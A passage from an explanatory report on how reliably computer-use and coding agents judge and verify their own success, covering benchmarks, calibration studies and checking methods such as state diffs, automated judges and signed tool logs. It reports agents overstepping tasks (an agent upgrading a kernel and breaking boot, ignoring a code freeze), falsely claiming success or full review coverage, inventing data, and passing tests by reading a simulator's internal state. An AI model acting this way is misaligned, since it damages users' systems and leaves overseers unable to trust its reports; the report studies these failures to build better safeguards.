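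Another agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and treated the task as finished without contacting that person. Most of the agents in the benchmark read web pages as text. One system that browsed visually had less trouble with a welcome pop-up that blocked the text-based agents, but it clicked the wrong elements more often. In a later version of the study, the best agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit.

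Agents have since become good at short desktop jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld, and the table of published results in *CURA* lists 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 72.4% for people. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced these jobs with 108 much longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents had up to 500 steps for each:

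| Model | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The top three could perform several actions per step, which helped the two Opus models. These results date from June 2026 and don't include Claude Opus 5 or later models, which may do better.

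A typical task has about 27 checkpoints, and the partial score gives credit for each one the agent passes. An agent that attaches the right receipts to an expense claim but enters the wrong account code can score well without producing a claim the company would accept. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Xu and colleagues halved the checkpoint credit for unfinished tasks, so partial scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

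In many of the failures, the agent treated a visible step as the end of the job. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the report, but the submitted version could still contain wrong fields or lack documents. In another task, a chat message changed the rules for approving purchases after the agent had started, and the agent continued with the old ones. Agents often noticed a problem but didn't repair it. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors.

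### Why data loss seems rarer

Documented data loss appears to be rarer with screen-operating agents than with coding agents. The losses at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and on the wiped Windows drives, all came from commands or direct requests to a service, not from clicks. The best-documented cases with screen-operating agents involve wasted hours, unfinished work and false claims.

The most likely explanation is that a click usually does less than a command. Deleting files through a desktop program affects only the selected items, and the program often asks for confirmation or moves them to a recycle bin, while one `rmdir` command can empty a drive. Where the agent runs also matters. Anthropic tells developers to run computer use in an isolated environment, while many coding agents work on a developer's own machine, next to live data and passwords. Screen agents also get stuck more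 often, which limits the harm they can do.

Part of the difference may be due to reporting, because someone whose agent changes one row of a spreadsheet is less likely to notice than a programmer with logs. The cases also don't show which kind of agent is more dangerous per hour of use, because there are no session counts.

One task in *OSWorld 2.0* supports the idea that working through the screen limits damage. The agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7, which stayed closer to the visible program, missed an approval but kept the workbook intact.

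This protection disappears when the agent stops using the screen. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work in the benchmark through code, direct requests or file operations. In about a third of their runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface that a user would see. When an unexpected prompt appeared in the office program LibreOffice, one agent repeatedly shut the program down and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Developers commonly give Claude a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard, and a command line lets it delete as much as any coding agent can.

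## Do agents know whether they have succeeded?

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find a computer on his network and log in to it. The agent was a simple program that let Claude run shell commands and read their output. Shlegeris then walked away and forgot about it, as he wrote in a post that Neowin quotes. The agent logged in to his desktop computer, which was all he had asked for, but it kept going. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, it upgraded software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and edited the boot settings, after which the computer would no longer start.

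Shlegeris shares the blame, because when he saw what the agent was doing he was "amused enough to just let it continue". But by then the agent had already done much more than he asked. Either it did not recognise that it had finished the job, or it did not treat that as a reason to stop.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found a similar fault in agents that navigate a space and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it never reported finishing and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. Most research looks at the opposite error, in which an agent thinks it has succeeded when it has failed.

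### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually study this by asking an agent for the percentage chance that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. They judge the answers on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, and likewise for other percentages. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails.

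Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, gives each an 80% chance of success, and completes three. Its success rate is 30%, so it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Its estimates also don't discriminate between the tasks it completed and the ones it failed, because it gave every task the same number.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half:

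$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{success}} > \hat p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat p_{\text{success}} = \hat p_{\text{failure}})$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With three successes and seven failures there are 21 pairs to compare. In the example they are all ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Other estimates for the same ten tasks would give different results:

| Estimates | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
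|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 80% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 30% for every task | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 90% for the three successes, 80% for the seven failures | 83% | 30% | 1 |

An agent that says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a user decide which results to check. The agent in the last row is the most overconfident of the three, but a user who checked every result with an estimate below 85% would catch every failure.

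### Before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that usually require changes to several files. The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the working agent. It could read files but not run or change anything. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished code changes, and in one version it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

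| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Nearly every average was too high. Seeing the finished patch brought Gemini's average down from 99% but made little difference to the other two. It didn't help any of the models tell good patches from bad ones. AUROC, which measures this, fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance.

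One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name that would be hard to find without an outside reference. After reading the patch, it gave 82%, saying that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task hard.

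Falling confidence during a run was a poor predictor of failure. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, and three quarters of the way through, its average estimate was below its true success rate. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and for Claude it fell slightly more in the successful ones. A user who stopped runs when confidence fell would have discarded good work along with bad.

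In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, even though the instructions told them that their estimates mattered more than their success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less so. Only four models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after the task than after the first step.

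The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Their estimates were therefore most informative fairly early in the run, before their confidence on the failed tasks had caught up.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether Claude models gain or lose confidence as they work. They used different models and tasks of different difficulty. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimating agent was also reading another agent's work, and its prompt told it to look for signs of confusion. Any of these could explain the conflict.

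Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their stated chances of success by offering them nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for correct code and costing a dollar for wrong code. The models accepted contracts when their estimate was above a certain level and declined when it was below, which was sensible given those estimates. This suggests that the estimates reflect something the models act on, although each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so the decision may simply have followed from the stated number. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would fail half of them, but after eight contracts the models' estimates were still above 50% on average.

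### Whether newer models do better

Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, and that models trained to reason at length were no better either. Claude models were an exception on short programming problems, where their overconfidence fell steadily as they became more capable.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents recreated a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests provided the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, often by more than 10 points.

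This may not reflect better self-knowledge, because Opus 5 was also much better at the task, with an average score of about 97. A model that gave itself 85 every time would overrate work worth 65 and underrate work worth 97 without being any better at judging its work. One hard case supports this reading. When asked to recreate the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly, but both guessed about 70 when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

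An agent can't see hidden tests, so some error in these scores is forgivable, but less so when the answer is in the agent's own record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the context window and to report the scope of their review. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line of it that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap.

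| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs that claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% |

Grok did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete runs, so its low figure is not a sign of candour. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the claims, but the file counts came directly from the tool calls.

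### Why agents overestimate

Agents are probably overconfident partly because, when they review their work, they are convinced by the same reasoning that produced their mistakes. But this can't be the main cause, because the agents that reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident without ever seeing the reasoning behind them. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain it either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a higher average chance of success (74%) than Gemini's (51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher (91%) than its own (72%).

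More reasoning does not reliably prevent false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also examined failed runs in simulated customer service. The share of these runs that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

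Agents can also mistake visible effort for progress. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relays a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an interrupted job, found most items on the task list ticked, ticked the rest, and declared the job complete without changing a single file. But false claims are also common when an agent has done little work. In the AppWorld runs, they were most frequent on the easiest tasks, where agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

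Another reason for coding agents' confidence is that their code runs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out business tasks by writing code. The agent got an immediate error if it misspelt a field name but no warning if it misunderstood the business, and it almost always reported success. In one case it decided, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards had to go in a fridge, and wrote working code on that basis. If the agent wrote its own tests, they would be based on the same misunderstanding, so passing them would also mislead it. However, the reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues couldn't run code, so they had no passing tests to reassure them.

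A more ordinary explanation fits more of the results. Models may have a habitual answer to questions about their own work and adjust it too little to the particular task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often scored themselves near 80 whatever the quality of the result. Before starting, both also predicted that most tasks would take roughly an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, which made it look well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and was off by a factor of four. *Done, But Not Sure* similarly raises the possibility that agents which report success after making no progress are using the report as a default way to end a run. None of this explains why the habitual answer is so high. One possible cause is training that rewards successful bluffing, which OpenAI described for GPT-5, but these studies didn't test it.

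### What improves the estimates

Telling a reviewing agent to look for bugs first helps. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, the agent's average estimate of the chance of success fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one task, a patch that failed was supposed to make the book catalogue Open Library return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

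The extra scrutiny more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 a task, and the benefit depended on the model. GPT lowered its estimates by the same amount for good and bad patches. Subtracting a fixed number from its ordinary estimates would do the same at no extra cost, and a statistical correction fitted to those estimates calibrated them much better than the extra scrutiny did. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches, which would help a user tell them from good ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

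A separate reviewer isn't much use if it relies on the same surface evidence as the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gave records of customer-service runs to five other models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, even with the full specification of what the agent should have done. They tended to judge a run successful if it ended in confident language. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored about 0.83. If a company checked the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, it would catch 72% of the false successes with the program and 13% with the best model. But half of the program's warnings would be false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline cases and tested on shop cases, or the other way round.

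Smyth and colleagues also tried requiring an agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

The more promising methods estimate success from the model's word probabilities or internal activity rather than from what the agent says. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate program on how the model's word-by-word probabilities change over a run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares this with a program that uses the model's internal activity when it chooses an action. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model working in a Linux shell, the AUROC was 0.63 using average word probabilities, 0.74 using their pattern over the run and 0.81 using internal activity. A method based on internal activity was best at distinguishing successful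 runs from failed ones in all nine combinations of model and task, so these models apparently contain information about their chances of success that their output probabilities don't show. Some of it may be information about how hard the task is, which would be useful but wouldn't amount to self-knowledge.

Training can also improve an agent's own estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model when its confidence at each step matched the outcome of the whole run. On recorded runs in text games and a simulated shop, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live runs of one of the games, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model on a week of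 real programming. Reading a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

### One dangerous step

An agent can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong every time about a rare kind of action, because most of the steps in the average are harmless ones, such as reading files. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, states 99% confidence in each, and is right about 99 of them. It is perfectly calibrated over the run, but that doesn't help if its one mistake was deleting a database.

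Confidence in a whole task doesn't show which step went wrong, as *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out. Nor can a user safely calculate confidence in the task by multiplying the confidence in each step, because the steps are often linked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But they succeed or fail together, so the true chance that both succeed is 50%. Similarly, if an agent is wrong about which database it is connected to, every later step that relies on the connection is wrong too.

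Very small risks are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one deletion in 1,000 wrong, a tester would need to watch about 3,000 comparable deletions without an error, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks. A company that could lose its customer records in one bad deletion might want a risk much lower than one in 1,000.

Training on final outcomes can also miss harmful steps. Hathidara's method treats a step as good if the run eventually succeeds. Shlegeris's agent found the computer and logged in, so a test that checked only for that would have marked the whole run as a success, including the steps that stopped the computer from booting.

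When an agent estimates whether it will succeed, it may be considering the wrong question. The PocketOS agent might have been right that deleting a volume would clear the credential mismatch, but it needed to know which data the volume held.

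## Checking the result of an action

An agent can check what an action did instead of estimating how likely it was to work. The easiest check is to read the exit code, which the shell already returns. More thorough checks include reading the changed data back, comparing the whole system before and after the action, and having a second model inspect the work.

### Exit codes and reading back

If an agent believes a command worked when it failed outright, the exit code corrects that belief. In the folder example, the agent can join its commands with `&&` instead of semicolons. The shell then stops at the first command that fails and returns that command's exit code, so a later success can't hide the error caused by the misspelt february.csv.

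Error messages can help only when the program treats the problem as an error. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) reports a manual analysis of 900 runs by three models. In one run, Llama 4 Maverick had to create a set of folders and files. Its Python code ran without an error, but the main folder did not exist afterwards. The model noticed this, but the code had printed nothing that could explain why. The model then looked up the current folder, which belonged to the test software, started building there instead, and ran out of turns.

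A read-after-write check takes one more call and corrects a false belief that a change took effect. In another task, Maverick had to count the customers in a data file, calculate their average age and save both figures. In 21 of its 22 successful runs, it first hit an error, typically because it had guessed a column name wrong, and its code handled the error by returning zero. It then read the saved file back, recognised that an average age of 0.0 was impossible, looked up the real column names and fixed the code.

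The check fails if the model reads the result without comparing it with the request. In a third task, the answer had to include a decimal point. Maverick saved 306765, read the file back, declared it correct, and told the user that the value was 306765.0. Reading a file back also can't show whether the data in it are true. In one run, Maverick couldn't get its code to work, so it saved a "hypothetical" 100 customers with an average age of 35.5. Reading that file back would only have confirmed that it contained the invented figures.

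Models often skip the check. Roig found that Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, usually didn't double-check its work when nobody had told it to. On one database task, it kept guessing the names of tables and columns and succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. When the prompt told it to look at the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30.

### Building the check into the tool

An agent can ignore an instruction to check, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze. A developer can instead give the agent a tool that refuses to move files until it has read the destination back:

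```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

def move_to_archive(folder, names):
    folder = Path(folder).resolve()      # the full path
    archive = folder / "archive"
    archive.mkdir()                      # stops with an error if this fails

    # Read the destination back before moving anything
    if archive not in folder.iterdir() or any(archive.iterdir()):
        return "STOPPED: archive is missing or not empty"

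    # Read the originals; a misspelt name stops the program here
    before = {name: (folder / name).read_bytes() for name in names}

    for name in names:
        shutil.move(folder / name, archive / name)

    # Read the result back and compare names and contents
    after = {f.name: f.read_bytes() for f in archive.iterdir()}
    if after != before:
        return f"FAILED: {archive} holds {sorted(after)}"
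    return f"OK: {archive} holds {sorted(after)}"
```

The agent supplies the starting folder and the three file names. If february.csv is misspelt on the disk, the program stops before moving any of the files. The reply gives the full path of the new folder, so the model can notice if the folder is in an unexpected place. For large files, the program should compare hashes instead of loading the contents into memory.

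A check on a command's result should not depend on the same text as the command. If a quoting fault sent Gupta's files to C:\, a listing that used the same quoted path might also have shown the contents of C:\, making the files appear to be in the right place. Listing the desktop's contents and looking for the new folder's name would have avoided this.

Timing can also make a check misleading. Another program may change the folder between the check and the move. Some online services return data from a copy that is slightly out of date, so a successful change can look like a failure, and the agent may make the change again.

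### Previews and tests the agent did not write

Reading back after a deletion is too late to prevent a mistake. A preview, or dry run, lists what a command would do without doing it, so the agent can correct a wrong belief about the command's target or extent before running it. `terraform plan` does this, and the file-editing tool in Roig's tests had an optional dry-run setting.

A preview takes only one more call, but a person or program has to read it before the action starts. Claude Code had begun applying Grigorev's plan before he noticed how long the plan was. A harness could require the agent to state the expected changes first, and block the action if the preview differs. In the folder example, the agent would state that three files should be moved and none deleted.

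A preview can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Terraform reduces this risk by letting users save a plan and apply exactly that plan. Many commands, including `rmdir`, have no preview. Printing the command first isn't a substitute, because the path in the June 2026 Cursor case looked correct until PowerShell parsed it.

Tests help catch a different mistake, which is believing that finished work does what the user wanted when it doesn't. If the agent writes the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstandings as the work. Tests written by someone else avoid this, but that person has to decide in advance what counts as correct, and the tests cover only what that person thought of.

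Independent tests can be wrong too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that control robots, notes that one benchmark later had to correct its test of whether an object was inside a container, because the original test passed some failed attempts. An agent that can read or run the tests may also find ways to pass them without doing the task properly. In a system called FAEA, a coding agent could try repeatedly to pass a success test, and its developers disqualified two solutions for reading the simulator's internal state or searching exhaustively. Another system, RHO, keeps the agent separate from the program that scores its work.

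### Comparing the state before and after

A state diff looks for every change, including ones nobody thought to test for. In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues save a copy of the service's data before the agent starts and another when it finishes. If $S$ is the set of records, then

$$\text{added} = S_{\text{after}} \setminus S_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{removed} = S_{\text{before}} \setminus S_{\text{after}}$$

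A record that keeps its identifier but has different contents counts as modified. Each task has a list of required changes, such as one new calendar event with a given title. Every change the agent makes must match a requirement or affect only fields that the task ignores, such as the time of the last update. If the agent makes any other change, it fails the task and scores zero, even if it did everything else correctly.

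In the folder example, each record would be a file's path and contents. The expected diff removes three files from the starting folder and adds the same three under `archive`. This catches more than the cheaper checks do:

| Fault | Exit code | Listing `archive` | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| february.csv stays behind | Caught, unless a later command hides it | Caught | Caught |
| The files go to a different folder | Missed | Caught | Caught |
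| The agent also deletes notes.txt | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The user meant last year's files | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last fault escapes the diff because whoever wrote the expected changes misunderstood the request.

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Google Calendar and the project-management service Linear. The results below are for agents without documentation. The score is the share of required changes that the agents made, and tasks with unexpected changes score zero. An agent passed a task only if it made all the required changes and no others.

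| Model | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

Partial credit can hide a lot of unfinished work. Grok scored slightly higher than Gemini but passed far fewer tasks. An agent's closing message affects neither the score nor the number of tasks passed. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

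After an error, agents that looked up the correct value tended to score higher, while agents that repeated the same call tended to fail. The stronger models also checked more often that the conditions for an action were met. These correlations don't prove that checking caused the better results, but they fit Roig's finding that DeepSeek V3.1 outperformed two other models largely by noticing and correcting its errors.

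A state diff takes a lot of work outside a benchmark because someone has to describe the expected changes, which users rarely do for an ordinary request. On a live system, the diff also includes changes made by other people. It covers only the data in the two copies, so a diff of Gupta's project folder would have shown that his files were gone, but not where they went. If the task is run on a copy of the system first, the diff shows the changes before they reach the real system, provided the copy is accurate and the agent is actually connected to it.

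### Tools that report the new state

The checks described so far require the agent or its developer to ask for more information. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead changed the tools to return this information automatically, without changing the model or its instructions.

The team studied 142 failed runs in five simulated settings: an airline, a shop, a file system, a customer database and a medical records system. In the file system, agents often lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong one. The team changed `cd`, the command for switching folders, to return the new folder's path and contents. In the medical system, a tool returned only some of a patient's records by default, and agents often assumed they had all of them. The team changed the tool to report how many records exist and how many the agent has received.

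Other changes targeted reasoning errors. Some tools sorted results or did calculations for the agent, some rejected requests that broke company rules, and some ran the agent's likely next call in advance.

Average success rates with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 rose by 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the setting. The average gain was 11.8% on the tasks the team had studied while designing the changes and 7.0% on new tasks. The 7.0% figure is the fairer estimate, though it is based on only 20 tasks per setting.

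These averages combine all the changes, so they don't show how much making the state visible contributed. Failure counts give some indication. With GPT-4.1 on the 30 studied tasks in each setting, failures from losing track of the current folder fell from three to one. Failures to find the necessary medical records fell from ten to none, but four medical tasks then failed because the agent ran out of turns or tokens. Outside the medical setting, the cost of running the models fell by 7.1% to 17.7%, mainly because agents needed fewer turns. In the medical setting, it rose by 29% to 33% because agents no longer stopped early with incomplete records.

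Changing a tool so that it checks the result of each action helps every agent that uses it, since the agent doesn't have to remember to check. But the tool can do this only if it has access to the new state, and a harness that only sends mouse clicks does not.

### Automated judges

An automated judge is a second model that receives the user's request and a record of the run, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can catch a misread request or an unwanted side effect without a test written for that task. It requires at least one more model query, and often many.

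*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. The verifier writes its criteria for success from the request alone, before it sees the run, because a model that wrote and scored the criteria in one step tailored them to what the agent had done. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the verifier relies on the screenshots. A separate step checks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.

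The team compared it with two older judges on two sets of runs that people had labelled, one of 140 and one of 106. Each cell gives the results for the two sets in that order:

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

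The new judge rarely accepts a failure but rejects almost a third of the successes. Switching WebVoyager's judge to the newer GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it accepted in the first set from 45% to 10%, but it also rejected 44% of the successes. Part of the improvement from using a newer model therefore comes from the judge being stricter overall.

Human labels are also imperfect. The verifier agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators of the second set changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed failures the first time, or the reasoning may have swayed them.

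The choice of judge can change a published result considerably. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge passed 90.6% of GPT-5's runs, and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%.

Long desktop tasks are harder to judge. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings that people made of themselves doing pairs of similar tasks. The researchers swapped the instructions within each pair to produce competent-looking runs that had done the wrong thing. On 528 difficult items, GPT-5.5 working through Codex accepted 10% of the wrong runs and rejected 28% of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code accepted 25% of the wrong runs and rejected 23% of the right ones. Opus accepted one run in which the person had also published a changelog that the instruction didn't ask for.

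The researchers selected these items because three other models often misjudged them, so error rates on ordinary tasks should be lower. GPT-5.5's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong runs, was 92.6% on the easier items and 80.9% on the difficult ones. But the recordings show people working, so the judges never encountered an agent's false claim of success.

Wrongful rejections matter more when the agent is usually right. If an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on the difficult items would accept about 59 runs, only two of them failures, and reject about 41, more than half of them successes. If the agent repeats a task that had succeeded, it may send a second email or place a second order. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robot study in which, even with a detector that caught every failure instantly, unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit once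 the false-alarm rate passed about 2% to 3%. A real monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate did worse than no monitor. The threshold will differ for office work, but a judge that wrongly rejects about a quarter of successful runs is poorly suited to restarting jobs automatically.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the errors LLM judges make when evaluating agents that use phone apps. The judges accept failures when a screen merely resembles the right one or the agent has done only part of the task. They also reject successes when the change isn't visible, such as when an item is deleted from a database. In those cases, the judge and the agent lack the same evidence.

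Models can be unreliable judges of written logs too. Roig tried using Claude Code and several other models to analyse the 900 runs before doing it by hand. The models gave plausible explanations and cited specific runs, but their findings did not always hold up when the researchers checked them.

### Whether a checker repeats the agent's mistakes

If the judge is the same model as the agent, it may be as easily convinced as the patch reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. One counterargument is that those reviewers were predicting whether code would work, which is often harder than reading what happened. A model that wrongly expects `mv` to have moved three files can still see that the directory listing shows only two.

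Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, provide a good test of this reply, because they used Gemini 3 Flash both for the agents and for every checker. Their checker starts after the agent has finished. It looks around the application, writes criteria, and then chooses what to inspect, such as a saved file, a database or a new screenshot. It can look again if the first result doesn't settle the question, and it can leave a run undecided. These are the results on OSWorld, with undecided runs counted as rejected:

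| Checker | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement from the recorded run | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| One program written to inspect the machine | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% |

Using the same model, VeriCUA halved the share of failures accepted, which supports the reply. But the program in the second row also read the machine's state, and it accepted nearly as many failures as the judge that had only the recording. A model has to choose what to read, and a badly chosen query returns accurate information about the wrong thing. Much of VeriCUA's advantage probably comes from being able to look around and try again. Some of it comes from leaving 22% of the runs undecided, which someone else would have to check.

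Reading the state doesn't help if the agent and the checker misunderstand the request in the same way. Using another company's model as the checker may not solve this. In one of Roig's database tasks, the order amount was already the revenue, but models from IBM, DeepSeek and Meta all sometimes multiplied it by a price from an irrelevant table. DeepSeek V3.1 did this in 10 of 30 runs. A checker that made the same error would have approved the result.

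Developers can also choose tasks that are easier to check. For training data, *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses synthetic environments instead of live websites where possible, partly because its judge for tasks that change data makes fewer labelling errors than the Universal Verifier.

### Tool records the model cannot write

A judge that reads a transcript must distinguish results returned by tools from results the model made up. In VeriCUA, the harness records each inspection, and the checker must cite one for every finding. The harness rejects any finding that cites a call that never ran. The agent's completion message can suggest where to look but can't by itself establish that a requirement has been met.

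A harness could also require claims in an agent's final report to cite the tool calls that support them. If the agent reported that all three tests passed, it would have to cite the call that ran them, and the harness would show the user the recorded output. This would expose claims about tests that never ran, but a person or program would still have to check that the output matched the claim.

If the log leaves the harness, a signature can show whether anyone has altered it. The harness would calculate a code for each tool call from the command, its output, the previous code and a secret key:

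$$s_i = \text{MAC}_k(c_i, o_i, s_{i-1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the command, $o_i$ the output, $k$ the key, and MAC a message authentication code, a standard way to detect changes to data. Anyone who has the key can recalculate the codes. Because each code depends on the one before it, the recalculated codes won't match the recorded ones if an earlier entry has been changed or removed. The calculation takes little compute, but the key must be stored where the agent can't read it, which rules out an ordinary file on the developer's machine.

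Signing a misleading result doesn't make it more informative. In the Box run, curl really did return an exit code of zero, and a signed copy would have been just as easy to misread. The log also has to include each command as the program received it, not only as the model wrote it.

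## Permissions, credentials and undo

A check corrects an agent's false belief only if something runs it and it tests what the agent is wrong about. When a false belief goes uncorrected, the damage depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone can undo its actions.

### Permission prompts and the modes that skip them

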